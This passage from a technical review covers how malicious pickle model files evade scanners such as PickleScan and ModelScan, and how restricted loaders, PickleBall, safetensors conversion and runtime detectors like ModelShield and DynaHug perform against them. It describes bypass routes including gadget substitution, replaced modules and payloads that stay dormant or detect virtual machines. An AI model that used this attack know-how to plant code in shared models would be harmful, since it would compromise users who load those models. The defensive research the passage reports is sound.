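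The gap between seven in 57 and six in ten probably comes mostly from the choice of files. Ali and Case picked a small set to represent different kinds of function, while Pradhan's team ran a much larger share of the published gadgets. The larger set is therefore a better measure of how many of those gadgets still work. Even the result more favorable to defenders leaves an attacker with several published functions to choose from.

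Ali and Case also tested ten ways of packaging or damaging a pickle file, some of them quite ordinary. PickleScan detected three and ModelScan detected two.

PickleScan's repairs to its own file-reading code worked well. The scanner caught the test file for the counting mistake and all five of Pradhan's "stacked" files, which contain several pickles in a row with the payload after the first. Scanners used to stop after the first pickle. PickleScan's developers changed theirs to keep reading, and this kind of fix doesn't depend on the payload.

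A correct denylist fix can still leave similar functions available, as each of PickleScan's three fixes for profilers did. Profilers are tools that run a program while measuring its speed, so their functions can also run an attacker's code. PickleScan's maintainer added one such function from PyTorch to the denylist on 22 August 2025 and another from Python's standard library four days later. A third, in a closely related module, was not added until 2 March 2026.

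Pradhan and colleagues call list updates "soft" patches because they treat a symptom. They point out that more than a hundred packages on PyPI can execute code, so an attacker can switch to one of those when a scanner blocks the old function. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456*, which describes one of the flaws fixed in 1.0.4, includes similar advice to treat unknown callables as dangerous by default or replace the denylist with an allowlist.

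Protect AI makes both ModelScan, which is free, and the scanner on Hugging Face that blocks the gadgets from Liu's team. ModelScan's low scores suggest that Protect AI never added most of the rules for blocking those gadgets to the free tool. A company that installed ModelScan after reading that Protect AI had fixed the problem would be wrong to assume it was protected.

### Publishing bypasses or holding them back

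Liu and colleagues released their search tool, prompts and working exploits with the final paper, while PickleScan's fixes were still under way. They acknowledged that malicious publishers could misuse the findings, but argued it was better to demonstrate the attacks before criminals used them.

In March 2026, Ali and Case found a Hugging Face model that used one of the loading routes the paper described to give an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. They believe it is the first documented use of that route in a real attack. The route had been public for seven months, yet none of the hub's scanners flagged the model in its first three days, when it had 108 downloads. Hugging Face removed it within two days of Ali and Case reporting it. Publication made the route easier to find, but the attacker may not have read the paper, since the route is an ordinary feature that anyone could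 have found in the framework's code.

RadicalNotion.AI's page counts 54 PickleScan flaws with public exploits, but none in the catalogue of flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knows attackers have used. This is little reassurance, because a victim may notice a malicious model without working out which flaw let it past the scanner. The attack that Ali and Case found shows that real cases happen.

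A better argument for publishing is that secrecy does little to stop a capable attacker, since anyone can download PickleScan and test files against it in private until one passes. Publishing also lets outsiders check whether developers have fixed the bypasses reported to them. Both re-tests relied on material from Liu's project, and without it a ModelScan user could hardly have discovered how few of the gadgets the tool catches.

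This is a good case for publishing the methods and results, but a weaker one for releasing working exploits before the fixes are ready, because those mainly help attackers who could not have built their own. Researchers could give the exploits to scanner developers immediately and to everyone else after a fixed period. Liu's team had already restricted its test uploads on Hugging Face so that only the scanning services could open them.

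The disclosure period needs an end date because some developers will never ship a fix. TorchServe's developers saw nothing to fix, and NVIDIA postponed its decision for a year. If the researchers had waited for every developer to finish, people who load models with those tools would still not know about the attack routes that remain open.

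## Loading only approved functions

A payload still runs if the scanner misses it or the user ignores the warning. A restricted loader reads the pickle itself and rejects any callable that isn't on an allowlist, so its developers don't have to predict which functions an attacker will choose. PickleScan caught seven of the 57 published gadget files. When Pradhan and colleagues tested the same files on PyTorch's restricted loader, it blocked them all.

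### Weights-only loading

PyTorch introduced weights-only loading in version 1.13, in 2022. In this mode, `torch.load` reads the file with PyTorch's own unpickler instead of Python's. The unpickler raises an error if the pickle names a callable that isn't on the approved list. According to PyTorch's manual, it also cannot import anything new while it reads the file, which removes the step that makes an ordinary pickle dangerous.

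The default allowlist covers what a plain state dict needs. Comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the source file for the mode, mention the functions that rebuild tensors, the class for a model's trainable parameters, and two dictionary classes from Python's standard library. The mode also restricts the BUILD instruction, which restores an object's saved state, to a few approved types.

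For more than two years, users had to turn the mode on themselves. PyTorch began warning of a change in version 2.4 and made the mode the default in 2.6. *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement by the developer mikaylagawarecki, cited an incident in which a ByteDance intern reportedly sabotaged training on a large computer cluster by putting harmful code in model checkpoints. Those files came from inside the organisation, so loading only colleagues' models would not have helped.

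State dicts of plain tensors still load. Complete model objects now fail to load, and files with NumPy arrays or customised tensor types load only after the user approves the extra callables. The error message gives two solutions, both meant only for files from a trusted source: turning the mode off, which removes all the protection, or adding the named callable to the allowlist.

Turning off the restricted mode is easier than using the allowlist, because a user may have to approve one callable, try again and get another error. PyTorch has a function that lists the unapproved callables in a file without loading it, but the list can be incomplete because some types, such as NumPy's number formats, are created only during loading. For old checkpoints that contain a complete model, the manual recommends turning the mode off. This is practical advice for a user's own files, but the restriction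 matters most for complete models from strangers.

An organisation can also set an environment variable that forces the mode on for every call to `torch.load`, including calls in third-party libraries. Some models will then fail to load, but a developer cannot turn off the protection by accident.

### How many models it refuses

Kellas and colleagues measured how often weights-only loading would block popular models on Hugging Face. They took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 repositories that offered only pickle models and listed each model's callables without loading it. Of the 1,426 repositories they could examine, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that weights-only loading would block. People downloaded from these repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

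Just 36 callables accounted for all the refusals, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. A slightly longer default list might therefore let many more models load. But PyTorch's developers would first have to make sure each new callable is harmless whatever arguments an attacker gives it.

Some libraries avoid the problem by switching the mode off. Flair does this in its loading function because its models need classes that PyTorch doesn't approve. Pradhan and colleagues name two more examples, fastai and Ultralytics, which publishes YOLO models. A user who calls such a library's loading function may never see the setting, and could wrongly assume that a new version of PyTorch protects them.

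The refusal rate depends heavily on the kind of model. Pradhan and colleagues tried the mode on 3,000 popular text-generation models, and it refused only 54 (1.8%). Kellas and colleagues tried it on 252 models from 16 libraries, and it refused 95 (37.7%). They had chosen libraries with their own model classes. The mode refused every model from four of them (flair, the speech library PyAnnote and two generations of YOLO) and loaded every model from the other 12.

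The restriction therefore causes little inconvenience for most language models, but users of some image and speech libraries cannot use it without approving more callables.

### Flaws in weights-only loading

An allowlist protects only against files that the loader checks against it. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-32434, reported in April that a file could run code even with weights-only loading turned on. The advisory rates the flaw critical and credits Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba Cloud.

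In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference that August, Zhou traced the problem to TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program able to run without Python. With the mode on, `torch.load` still accepted TorchScript files, and Zhou found flaws in the engine that runs them. The pickle allowlist did not cover these files, so it did not stop the attack. Scanners have failed in a similar way on containers they did not expect.

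PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, which also made the mode the default, so the flaw never affected people who had the mode on only by default. It affected more careful users, who had turned the mode on in an older version because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was in the rewritten pickle machine. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (January 2026) reports that the machine did not check that instructions for filling a dictionary were acting on a dictionary. OSV's full record adds that a file could declare one size for a block of tensor data and supply another. A malicious file could use these gaps to corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. Zhou found this flaw too, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0.

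A stricter list of callables would not have prevented CVE-2026-24747, because the file could exploit it without calling a forbidden function. PyTorch's manual warns that memory corruption might still be possible with the mode on, and that a file can also produce unexpected objects that corrupt memory later, when other code uses them. The mode also does not protect against files designed to crash the program or exhaust the computer's resources.

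Writing for the security company Cato Networks in April, Cherny (2026) reported a PyTorch flaw that could make the program write beyond its allotted memory even in the mode that loads only approved functions. More bugs of this kind are likely because the loader has to process complicated, untrusted data quickly.

Fixes also take time to reach users. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, the US government's record, lists every version before 2.10.0 as vulnerable. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* shows that two Debian releases still packaged vulnerable versions, 1.13.1 and 2.6.0. Version 1.13.1 is also too old to have weights-only loading as the default.

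Even so, the mode is much stronger than a denylist. Neither of the flaws Zhou described came from a dangerous function on the allowlist, whereas most of PickleScan's known flaws are dangerous functions missing from its denylist, which anyone can search for. Turning memory corruption into a reliable attack usually takes more skill than calling an unlisted function. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, still advises running untrusted models in an isolated environment.

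### A separate allowlist for each library

PyTorch's developers have to choose one default list of approved callables for all users. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to produce a separate list for each library, so that a flair model can use flair's classes without making them available to every other model. PickleBall derives each list from the library's source code. A benign model needs only the callables that rebuild its own objects, and PickleBall can identify most of these from the definition of the model's class.

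Their paper illustrates the method with a small library. It has a class called `Model`, which stores its weights in an object of the class `Tensor`. The `Tensor` class has a `__reduce__` method that tells pickle to rebuild the object by calling a function that reads weights from a file. PickleBall analyses the library as follows:

1. It starts with `Model`. This class has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall permits a pickle to import it, then looks up its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It finds `Tensor`.
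2. It examines `Tensor`, finds the `__reduce__` method and permits a pickle to import and call the weight-reading function.
3. It checks the types of that function's arguments. The only argument is a file name, which is plain text, so there is nothing left to examine.

The finished policy lets a pickle import two callables and call one of them. A call to an operating system command would fail without anyone having to list that command as dangerous.

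Real libraries are harder to analyse because a Python variable can hold any type of object, and a program can add attributes while it runs. PickleBall may therefore permit classes that no model needs or miss some that a model needs, and it handles these two errors differently.

PickleBall separates permission to import from permission to call, which limits the danger from an overlong list. A pickle that may only import a class can refer to it or create a blank object from it, but cannot call it with arguments the attacker chooses. PickleBall's policy for flair permits 1,186 imports but only 62 calls, while the flair models in the test used 34 imports and six calls. PickleBall also prevents a pickle from relabelling an import-only callable as one it may call.

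If a model uses a callable that the policy lacks, PickleBall replaces it with a stub and continues loading. The stub only raises a security error if the program tries to use it. This helps because many models contain leftovers from training that users don't need to run the model, such as the settings of the optimiser (the part of the training program that adjusts the weights). Twelve flair models loaded despite such gaps in the policy. The stub also stops a payload that waits until the program calls one of the model's methods.

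### How PickleBall performed

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. They took 82 of the malicious models from earlier searches of Hugging Face and built the other two to evade scanners. A harmless model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same output for a test input as it did when loaded with ordinary pickle.

| Tool | Malicious files stopped or flagged (of 84) | Harmless files stopped or flagged (of 252) |
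|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| Weights-only loading | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

PickleBall blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for weights-only loading. The improvement came from the four libraries where weights-only loading had rejected every model. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 flair models and 10 of 14 PyAnnote models, but only 19 of 63 YOLO models.

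The YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues attribute these to inconsistent naming, because some files put the library's name in front of a class name and others refer to the same class without it. Better software could probably fix much of this. Other failures are harder to fix, such as those of two speech models that loaded successfully but then tried to load another pickle, which called a function outside the policy. Stopping them was arguably right, since the second file could have contained a payload.

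PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is limited evidence of its security. The malicious files called functions such as `eval`, which no benign model in the test needed, so any sensible allowlist would have blocked them. The test did not include an attacker who knew PickleBall's policy and tried to do harm using only permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out. Such an attacker would have around 60 functions to work with, far fewer than in all of Python.

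PickleBall increased pickle loading time by an average of 2.62%, and by a median of 0.42 milliseconds (1.75%), compared with the version of the pickle machine written in Python. Many programs use a faster version written in C, so switching to PickleBall could slow them by a larger percentage. The delay would probably still be small compared with the time needed to read gigabytes of weights.

Creating a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library on a laptop, but the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each, because their analysis tool could not read newer Python features. They also used PyTorch's own weights-only list for classes built on its standard model class.

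The main obstacle for ordinary users is that someone has to create and maintain the policies. Kellas and colleagues suggest that library developers could generate a new policy with each release. This seems best, since flair's developers, for example, know which classes their models need but currently have to switch off protection for everyone. Until developers do this, users have to supply the library's source code and the name of the model's class. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their experiment because they would have had to do this for thousands of models.

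### When the code behind an approved name is not genuine

These loaders depend on approved names still referring to the code that developers reviewed. Pradhan and colleagues tested cases where they do not, using attacks in which the victim follows installation instructions on the model's page.

The researchers made three malicious versions of each of 1,000 harmless text-generation models from Hugging Face, for a total of 3,000. In the first version, the payload used an existing public package that can run commands. In the second, it used a Python file supplied with the model. In the third, the attacker provided a package that replaced a trusted module with an altered copy, so the pickle contained only approved names. The researchers also scanned 3,000 other models, the most liked in the same category, to measure false positives.

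| Tool | Public package, caught (of 1,000) | Supplied file, caught (of 1,000) | Replaced module, caught (of 1,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only loading | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

ModelTracer, which runs each model and monitors its requests to the operating system, did best overall because it doesn't rely on names. PickleScan's zeros probably don't count its "suspicious" warnings. Hugging Face's version gave that warning for sample files from the first two sets, but none of the hub's five scans flagged the sample with a replaced module.

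Weights-only loading blocked every model in the first two sets, so those attacks work only if the victim turns it off. Its 39 detections in the third set came only from an unrelated rule about how a pickle may modify a dictionary. After the researchers adjusted their method, weights-only loading blocked none of the new files.

Pradhan and colleagues propose an integrity check on the Python installation. Before trusting an approved module from the standard library, the loader checks which folder it came from. Python keeps its own modules separate from packages installed later, so a standard module in the folder for installed packages is a sign of tampering. With this check, weights-only loading blocked all 3,000 malicious models and refused the same 54 harmless ones as before.

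The check adds little overhead and is worth adding, but the researchers tested it only against the attack it was designed to catch. It would miss a file that an attacker altered in the correct folder. A check that runs inside a compromised Python installation also relies on information from that installation, which may be false.

### Whether the victim is already compromised

Anyone who installs an attacker's package is arguably compromised before loading the model. The attacker's code can run during installation and will run when the package is used. The attacker could therefore put the whole payload in the package and publish a harmless model. On this view, the replaced-module attack shows only that people shouldn't install software from strangers, which has little to do with PyTorch's loader.

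That objection is mostly right about the third set of models. The attack gives an attacker little power beyond what the package already provided, and no list of callables can protect a program whose libraries someone else controls. It would be unfair to call the attack a flaw in weights-only loading in the same sense as Zhou's findings, where the victim only had to load a file.

Splitting an attack between a package and a model may still help an attacker avoid detection. The package does nothing until it receives instructions, and the model contains only approved names, so a company that checks them separately could find each less suspicious than a complete payload. But the altered package must contain code that executes whatever text it receives, which a good package scanner should detect.

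The objection does not apply to the first set, because there the model file does carry the attack. A public package for running commands has honest uses, and a victim who installs it is safe until a harmful model calls it. Weights-only loading caught all 1,000 of these models, so the practical advice is to be suspicious of a model page that asks the user both to install an unfamiliar package and to turn off weights-only loading. This is hard to do when respected libraries also turn it off.

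Requests to install packages are also normal, though less so for the best-known models. Pradhan and colleagues found lists of required packages in 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. They suggest that hubs scan these lists for packages with known security flaws. This would catch outdated software but probably not an attacker's newly published package, since nobody would have reported it yet.

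### Fickling's two very different scores

Fickling flagged 94.5% of the harmless models in the same experiment. Trail of Bits reported a false positive rate of about 1% in its own benchmark.

The two tests probably used different parts of Fickling. Trail of Bits describes a protective mode, turned on with one line of code, that applies the machine-learning allowlist while Python loads a file. Pradhan and colleagues called Fickling's general function for analysing a pickle's safety. That function flagged many imports that PyTorch approves, which suggests it was not using a list designed for models.

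Fickling still flagged 2,374 harmless models after the researchers added PyTorch's approved names to its list. Nearly all of these failed a separate analysis of how data moves through the pickle and received a milder warning. The longer list made Fickling miss all 1,000 models with a replaced module until the researchers added their integrity check. With the original list, Fickling had caught those models only because it flagged nearly everything.

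Fickling's score on harmless models was slightly worse than the table suggests. It did not flag 166 of the 3,000 models, but it had crashed on 24 of those, and the researchers counted the crashes as correct passes. For a user who won't load a file if the scan crashes, Fickling cleared only 142.

Neither result establishes how often Fickling's protective mode would interrupt ordinary work, so a company considering the tool should try it on the models it already uses.

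### Allowlists in formats without pickle

Checking names can also fail in formats that describe a model as data. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined two loaders that advertise protection while still restoring complete models: Keras's "safe mode" and Skops, which saves models from scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning. Both store the model's structure as JSON text, but that text names Python classes and functions that the loader must find and use.

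Researchers found six flaws that let a model file run code. In Keras, a file could name an ordinary Python function as though it were a layer of the model (CVE-2025-1550). Keras 3.9 limited imports to a few trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers then showed that functions inside Keras could turn safe mode off while a file was loading (CVE-2025-9906). Keras added stricter checks on individual objects, because approving a whole library had left too much available to an attacker.

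Two of the Skops flaws arose because Skops checked one part of the file and then acted on another. Skops has the user review any type it doesn't already trust, but a user could approve something harmless and the loader would run something else. Version 0.12.0 fixed the mismatch.

Keras also ignored safe mode, without warning, when it loaded models in an older format (CVE-2025-9905). Google's security team first declined to treat this as a security flaw, telling the researchers it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers disagreed and fixed it in version 3.11.3. Many users will never read about the setting's limits, so its name matters. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, security-related names and claims strongly influenced how safe people felt.

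### Converting models to safetensors

Safetensors files cannot name functions for a loader to call. A converter reads the tensors from a pickle and writes them to a new safetensors file, leaving behind every pickle instruction, including any payload. Someone who loads only the new file doesn't need a denylist or an allowlist, but still relies on the safetensors library to read the numbers correctly.

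Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in 2023 and found that it did not properly compare the sizes in the header with the amount of data. An attacker could therefore append extra content and make one file valid in two formats, and two programs could then load it as different models. The developers fixed this by adding the missing check. The flaw could mislead users about which model they had, but it did not let a safetensors file call functions.

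Digregorio and colleagues point out that a converted model still depends on separate code for its structure. Conversion gives little protection if that code comes from the same untrusted source as the weights. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, notes that some newer formats describe the processing steps as data rather than code. The Keras flaws show that a loader can still turn such a description into a function call.

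The old pickle may also remain available, as it does for Meta's Llama 3.1. Other people then adapt popular models and add new pickles. Kellas and colleagues found versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle containing the training settings. Few people who run the model need that file, so publishers could save the settings as JSON or leave them out.

Converting a model can itself be risky. In February 2024, The Hacker News reported that researchers had found a way to compromise Hugging Face's conversion service and hijack models users submitted. An attacker who controls such a service can tamper with many publishers' models, including those whose original files were harmless. A converter can reduce the risk by using weights-only loading and running each conversion in isolation.

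The models that are easiest to convert to safetensors are also the ones that benefit least. A plain state dict is easy to convert, but weights-only loading can already open it fairly safely. A flair model that consists of many Python objects is more dangerous to load and harder to convert. Flair's developers would have to save the weights separately and write code to rebuild everything else. Volunteers who maintain a small library may not have time to do this, and their users may still need to open older models.

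People also keep using pickle out of habit. PyTorch's save command still produces a pickle by default, according to the May 2026 version of its manual, so a student who follows the basic instructions will create one. In 2026, SecurityBrief reported that the PyTorch Foundation had taken on safetensors as a hosted project, alongside PyTorch. Closer cooperation between the two projects could make safetensors the usual choice for saving weights. Changing the default would probably do more than asking each publisher to convert, but it would affect only new files, so people would still need a restricted loader for old ones.

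## Running the model and judging its behaviour

A hub can also use runtime analysis, which means loading each uploaded model on an isolated machine and judging it by what it does there. This method can examine models that a restricted loader refuses to open, and it doesn't need a list of dangerous Python functions.

### Why behaviour is harder to disguise than a name

To open a file, connect to a network or start another program, a Python program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has a few hundred kinds of system call, while Python's libraries contain many thousands of functions that can lead to one.

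If a payload is meant to run a command, the kernel receives a request to start a program, however the attacker hid the payload in the model file. Replacing a denylisted function with a gadget changes the names in the pickle but doesn't remove that request. Neither does putting the pickle in an unusual archive, because the loader unpacks it before the payload runs. ModelShield, the runtime detector that Ali and Case present in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, caught all 29 published bypass variants they tried, including several that no static scanner in the test detected.

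### Telling the model's actions from the framework's

Loading even a harmless model with `torch.load` can cause thousands of system calls as PyTorch opens its own library files and prepares the graphics card. In the kernel's records, these look the same as system calls made by a payload.

This problem affected ModelTracer, which Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) ran on 12,973 Hugging Face models in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. ModelTracer recorded Python function calls as well as system calls, and flagged any model that took one of a few suspicious actions while loading, such as starting a program or opening a socket (an endpoint for network communication).

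ModelTracer flagged 86 model files, and the researchers judged 14 of them malicious after reviewing the records by hand. The other 72 opened a socket that could reach only the same computer and closed it immediately, probably to test the networking software. A rule that checks one system call at a time cannot distinguish this from the start of an attack.

Casey and colleagues also reviewed a random sample of 383 models for attacks the tool had missed, and found none. This is weak evidence because malicious models are rare. If the tool had missed 50 malicious models among the 12,973, a sample of that size would have had almost a one in four chance of including none of them.

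A runtime tool also has to get the payload to run. Some payloads run during loading, but others wait until somebody uses the model, so the tool has to give the model a suitable input. The test machine also needs the right operating system and packages. Because the tool deliberately runs possible malware, it needs strong isolation. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their scanner comparison because they considered it unsafe to run on a local computer.

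### How ModelShield examines a model

ModelShield supports 17 machine-learning frameworks and 36 file formats. It examines a model as follows:

1. It works out the file format from the model's settings, the file extension and the first bytes of the file. It then generates an input of the right kind, such as a random image for a vision model.
2. It puts a wrapper around the framework's loading function. When loading starts, the wrapper records an identifier for this load in a table inside the kernel, next to the number of the thread that is doing the loading. (A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a program can run at the same time.)
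3. A small monitoring program in the kernel records each system call and its details. It looks up the thread in the table and attaches the identifier to the record.
4. If the thread starts another thread or program, ModelShield copies the identifier to that one too. A payload therefore cannot escape attribution by handing its work to a new process.
5. Once the model has loaded, ModelShield wraps the model's own methods, runs it on the generated input and records those system calls separately.
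6. It compares both sets of records with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour.

The identifier separates the loading of this model from everything else on the machine. PyTorch's actions and the payload's occur during the same call to the loading function, so the identifier can't separate them, and ModelShield relies on the patterns to tell them apart.

Each pattern is a series of steps in a fixed order. For example, a program matches the pattern for stealing an SSH key (a file that lets its owner log in to other computers) if it opens a file of credentials, reads it, connects to an outside address and then sends data. A model that only reads a sensitive file usually raises no alarm.

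Checking the order alone would still cause false alarms. A harmless model might read the computer's list of network addresses and later connect to a server to download its weights. ModelShield therefore also checks that the steps belong together. It raises an alarm only if the program reads the same file it opened, sends data through the same socket it connected, and sends roughly as much data as it read, allowing for common encodings that make data longer.

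The 195 patterns are also a denylist, but they list behaviours instead of functions. Ali and Case looked for gaps by giving GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. GPT-5.5 found one model that ran an operating system command, and they added a pattern for it. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, and stated one of them confidently, about a model that had only searched Python's folders twice. The list can still have gaps, but each entry covers every function that produces the behaviour, so attackers have far fewer substitutes to try.

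### Accuracy on 336 files

Ali and Case tested ModelShield on the 252 harmless and 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues had assembled to evaluate PickleBall. They also ran four static scanners on the same files.

| Tool | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 |
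| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield was the only tool with no false positives, but it missed 37 malicious files, far more than any static scanner except Fickling. Ali and Case examined each miss:

- 23 files ran without doing anything ModelShield considers harmful. Sixteen of them only printed a message.
- Nine needed something that the test machine lacked. Four were written for Windows, and five required extra Python packages.
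- Four had broken payloads, for example with a syntax error.
- One contained no payload and was in the malicious set by mistake.

When Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught those five files too. Without the 28 files that were harmless in practice, 56 remain. ModelShield caught 47 of them (84%) at first and 52 (93%) with the packages installed.

Leaving out those files is fair when the question is whether ModelShield recognises an attack it observes. A hub may still want to remove them, because a file that prints a message has already run its author's code, and the author could later upload a more harmful version. The four Windows files are a more serious gap, because many people use Windows and ModelShield runs only on Linux.

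The static scanners made different mistakes. PickleScan and ModelScan wrongly flagged the same 16 files because they contained `getattr`. Many of ModelAudit's 91 false positives were unrelated to pickle's callables. One of its rules, for a memory-corruption flaw in PyTorch, also matched ordinary dictionaries of weights. Ali and Case report that Fickling could not read PyTorch archives, which explains the attacks it missed but not its alarms on all 252 harmless files. They may have counted failed scans as alarms for harmless files and as misses for malicious ones.

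### A scan of 145,000 uploads

Ali and Case then ran ModelShield on models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Nineteen of these did nothing harmful until after loading, so a tool that monitored only the loading step would have missed them.

| Tool | Share of the 41 caught | Median time per model |
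|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 2.33 seconds |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 0.07 seconds |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 0.06 seconds |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 2.45 seconds |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 12.34 seconds |

ModelShield scores 100% by definition, because the 41 models are the ones it found. The other rows are informative, but they cover only attacks that a runtime tool can detect, which favours ModelShield.

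In a second, fairer check, Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models and reviewed the 565 that at least one scanner flagged. Eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their payloads could run, and the third read a sensitive file but took no further harmful action. The static scanners flagged these three, but together they also raised 557 false alarms. Eight models are too few for a reliable detection rate, but they confirm that ModelShield misses some attacks on public hubs.

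ModelShield is slower than PickleScan, but fast enough for a hub to use. It finished 90% of models within 35.5 seconds, and one copy can analyse about 4,856 models a day. The Hugging Face sample averaged 2,500 uploads a day, so one copy could have kept up, not counting download time. The test covered files of up to 5 gigabytes and stopped any analysis that ran longer than five minutes.

Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August. It scanned 224,164 more models and found another 105 that were malicious, a slightly higher rate than in the first scan.

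### Learning what normal loading looks like

A tool can also learn how harmless models behave and flag anything unusual. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) built such a tool, DynaHug, which they describe in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*. They took about 2,000 of Hugging Face's most-liked models for one task, such as generating text, loaded each in isolation and counted how often it made each kind of system call. They trained a classifier to draw a boundary around these counts. DynaHug treats any model outside the boundary as malicious.

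For text generation, DynaHug wrongly flagged one of 2,025 harmless models and missed 14 of 2,025 malicious ones. A version that recorded whether each system call occurred, but not how often, missed 339, presumably because harmless and malicious models mostly make the same kinds of call in different numbers. DynaHug's false positive rates were higher for the other two tasks tested, at 0.9% and 1.4%.

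The malicious set was less varied than its size suggests, because the researchers made 2,000 of its 2,025 files by repeatedly inserting 64 known payloads and 20 new ones into harmless models. They also gave system-call records directly to GPT-5.2, another OpenAI language model. It missed 221 malicious models and wrongly flagged 12 harmless ones, a respectable result given that it had no training on models' behaviour.

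DynaHug did much worse when Ali and Case tested it on the 336 files from the PickleBall evaluation, flagging every one, including all 252 harmless models. They had used its text-generation classifier on models for many other tasks, which its developers did not intend. But a hub would often face the same problem, because publishers can label a model with the wrong task or none at all. The number of system calls also varies with the computer and the installed software, so a classifier trained on one machine may need retraining for another.

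*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, June 2026) defines normal behaviour by rules instead. Its system divides a model's use into loading, inference (producing an output) and training. It translates system calls into broader actions, such as creating a process, and checks them against an allowlist of the actions expected in each phase. Any other action counts as a violation, so the system can catch an attack that nobody has described before.

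The researchers ran the system on 77,974 real models, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from the PickleBall dataset. They report no false positives or false negatives in the introduction, but describe the false positive rate as "close-to-zero" in the abstract. ModelShield missed 37 files in nearly the same PickleBall dataset. The difference probably comes largely from what each team counted as an attack. Digregorio and colleagues counted only behaviour that tries to compromise the computer, which would exclude a payload that prints a message.

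An allowlist of behaviours should be easier to maintain than one of callables, because a new library rarely needs a new kind of access to the computer. It could still cause false alarms if a framework starts doing something unusual but harmless, such as downloading an extra file during inference.

### Classifying a file without running it

Machine learning can also help a static scanner. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, count how often each pickle instruction occurs in a file, convert the counts to percentages and train a classifier on them. They used 727 pickle files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. Their classifier ignores the names of callables, so its result doesn't depend on whether a gadget is on a scanner's list. It takes less than a millisecond per file.

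The paper's best classifier has a reported F1 score of 90.01%, compared with 62.75% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files that a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The comparison overstates the classifier's advantage, because the scanners' scores are for malicious files only, while 90.01% matches the average of the classifier's F1 scores for malicious and harmless files. The detection rates in the paper correspond to catching 14 of 16 malicious test files and wrongly flagging four of 130 harmless ones, which gives an F1 score of about 82% for malicious files alone.

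SafePickle's classifier also worked less well on unfamiliar files. When the researchers trained it on their own collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it caught 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones. PickleScan did better, catching 97% and wrongly flagging 7%. The paper reports an F1 score of 81.22% for SafePickle in this test, but calculating F1 with the usual formula from the paper's rates and file counts gives about 59%.

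SafePickle caught all nine files that the researchers rebuilt from Liu and colleagues' study of pickles in unusual containers. But the test set had no harmless files in the same containers, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier could tell malicious files from harmless ones.

Instruction percentages are a weak signal for large models, because a payload may need only a few instructions and hardly changes the percentages in a pickle that has thousands. Ohayon and colleagues leave deliberate manipulation of the counts for future work. For now, SafePickle seems more useful as one warning sign among several than as a replacement for PickleScan.

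### Payloads that stay dormant

Runtime analysis can detect only what happens during the test. A payload may wait for a particular input, a later time or some feature of the victim's computer, so a model that passes may still be dangerous. Testing for longer or with more inputs would catch some of these payloads, but no finite test can cover every condition an attacker might choose.

A payload that holds back its attack can still leave traces. Nambiar and colleagues tested DynaHug on four harder payloads, including one that delayed its attack and one that first checked whether it was in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts often use. DynaHug caught all four. It caught the one that checked for a virtual machine because the check made extra file reads that harmless models don't make. ModelTracer missed that payload because reading files was not on its list of suspicious actions.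 The results are encouraging, but four examples are little evidence of how DynaHug would do against an attacker who studied it.

A static scanner has an advantage against a dormant payload, because the payload's instructions are in the file whether or not they run. Ali and Case therefore recommend static scanning as well as running the model. An attacker must then both hide the payload's instructions and delay its behaviour, which is harder than doing either alone.

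### What happens when malicious files are rare

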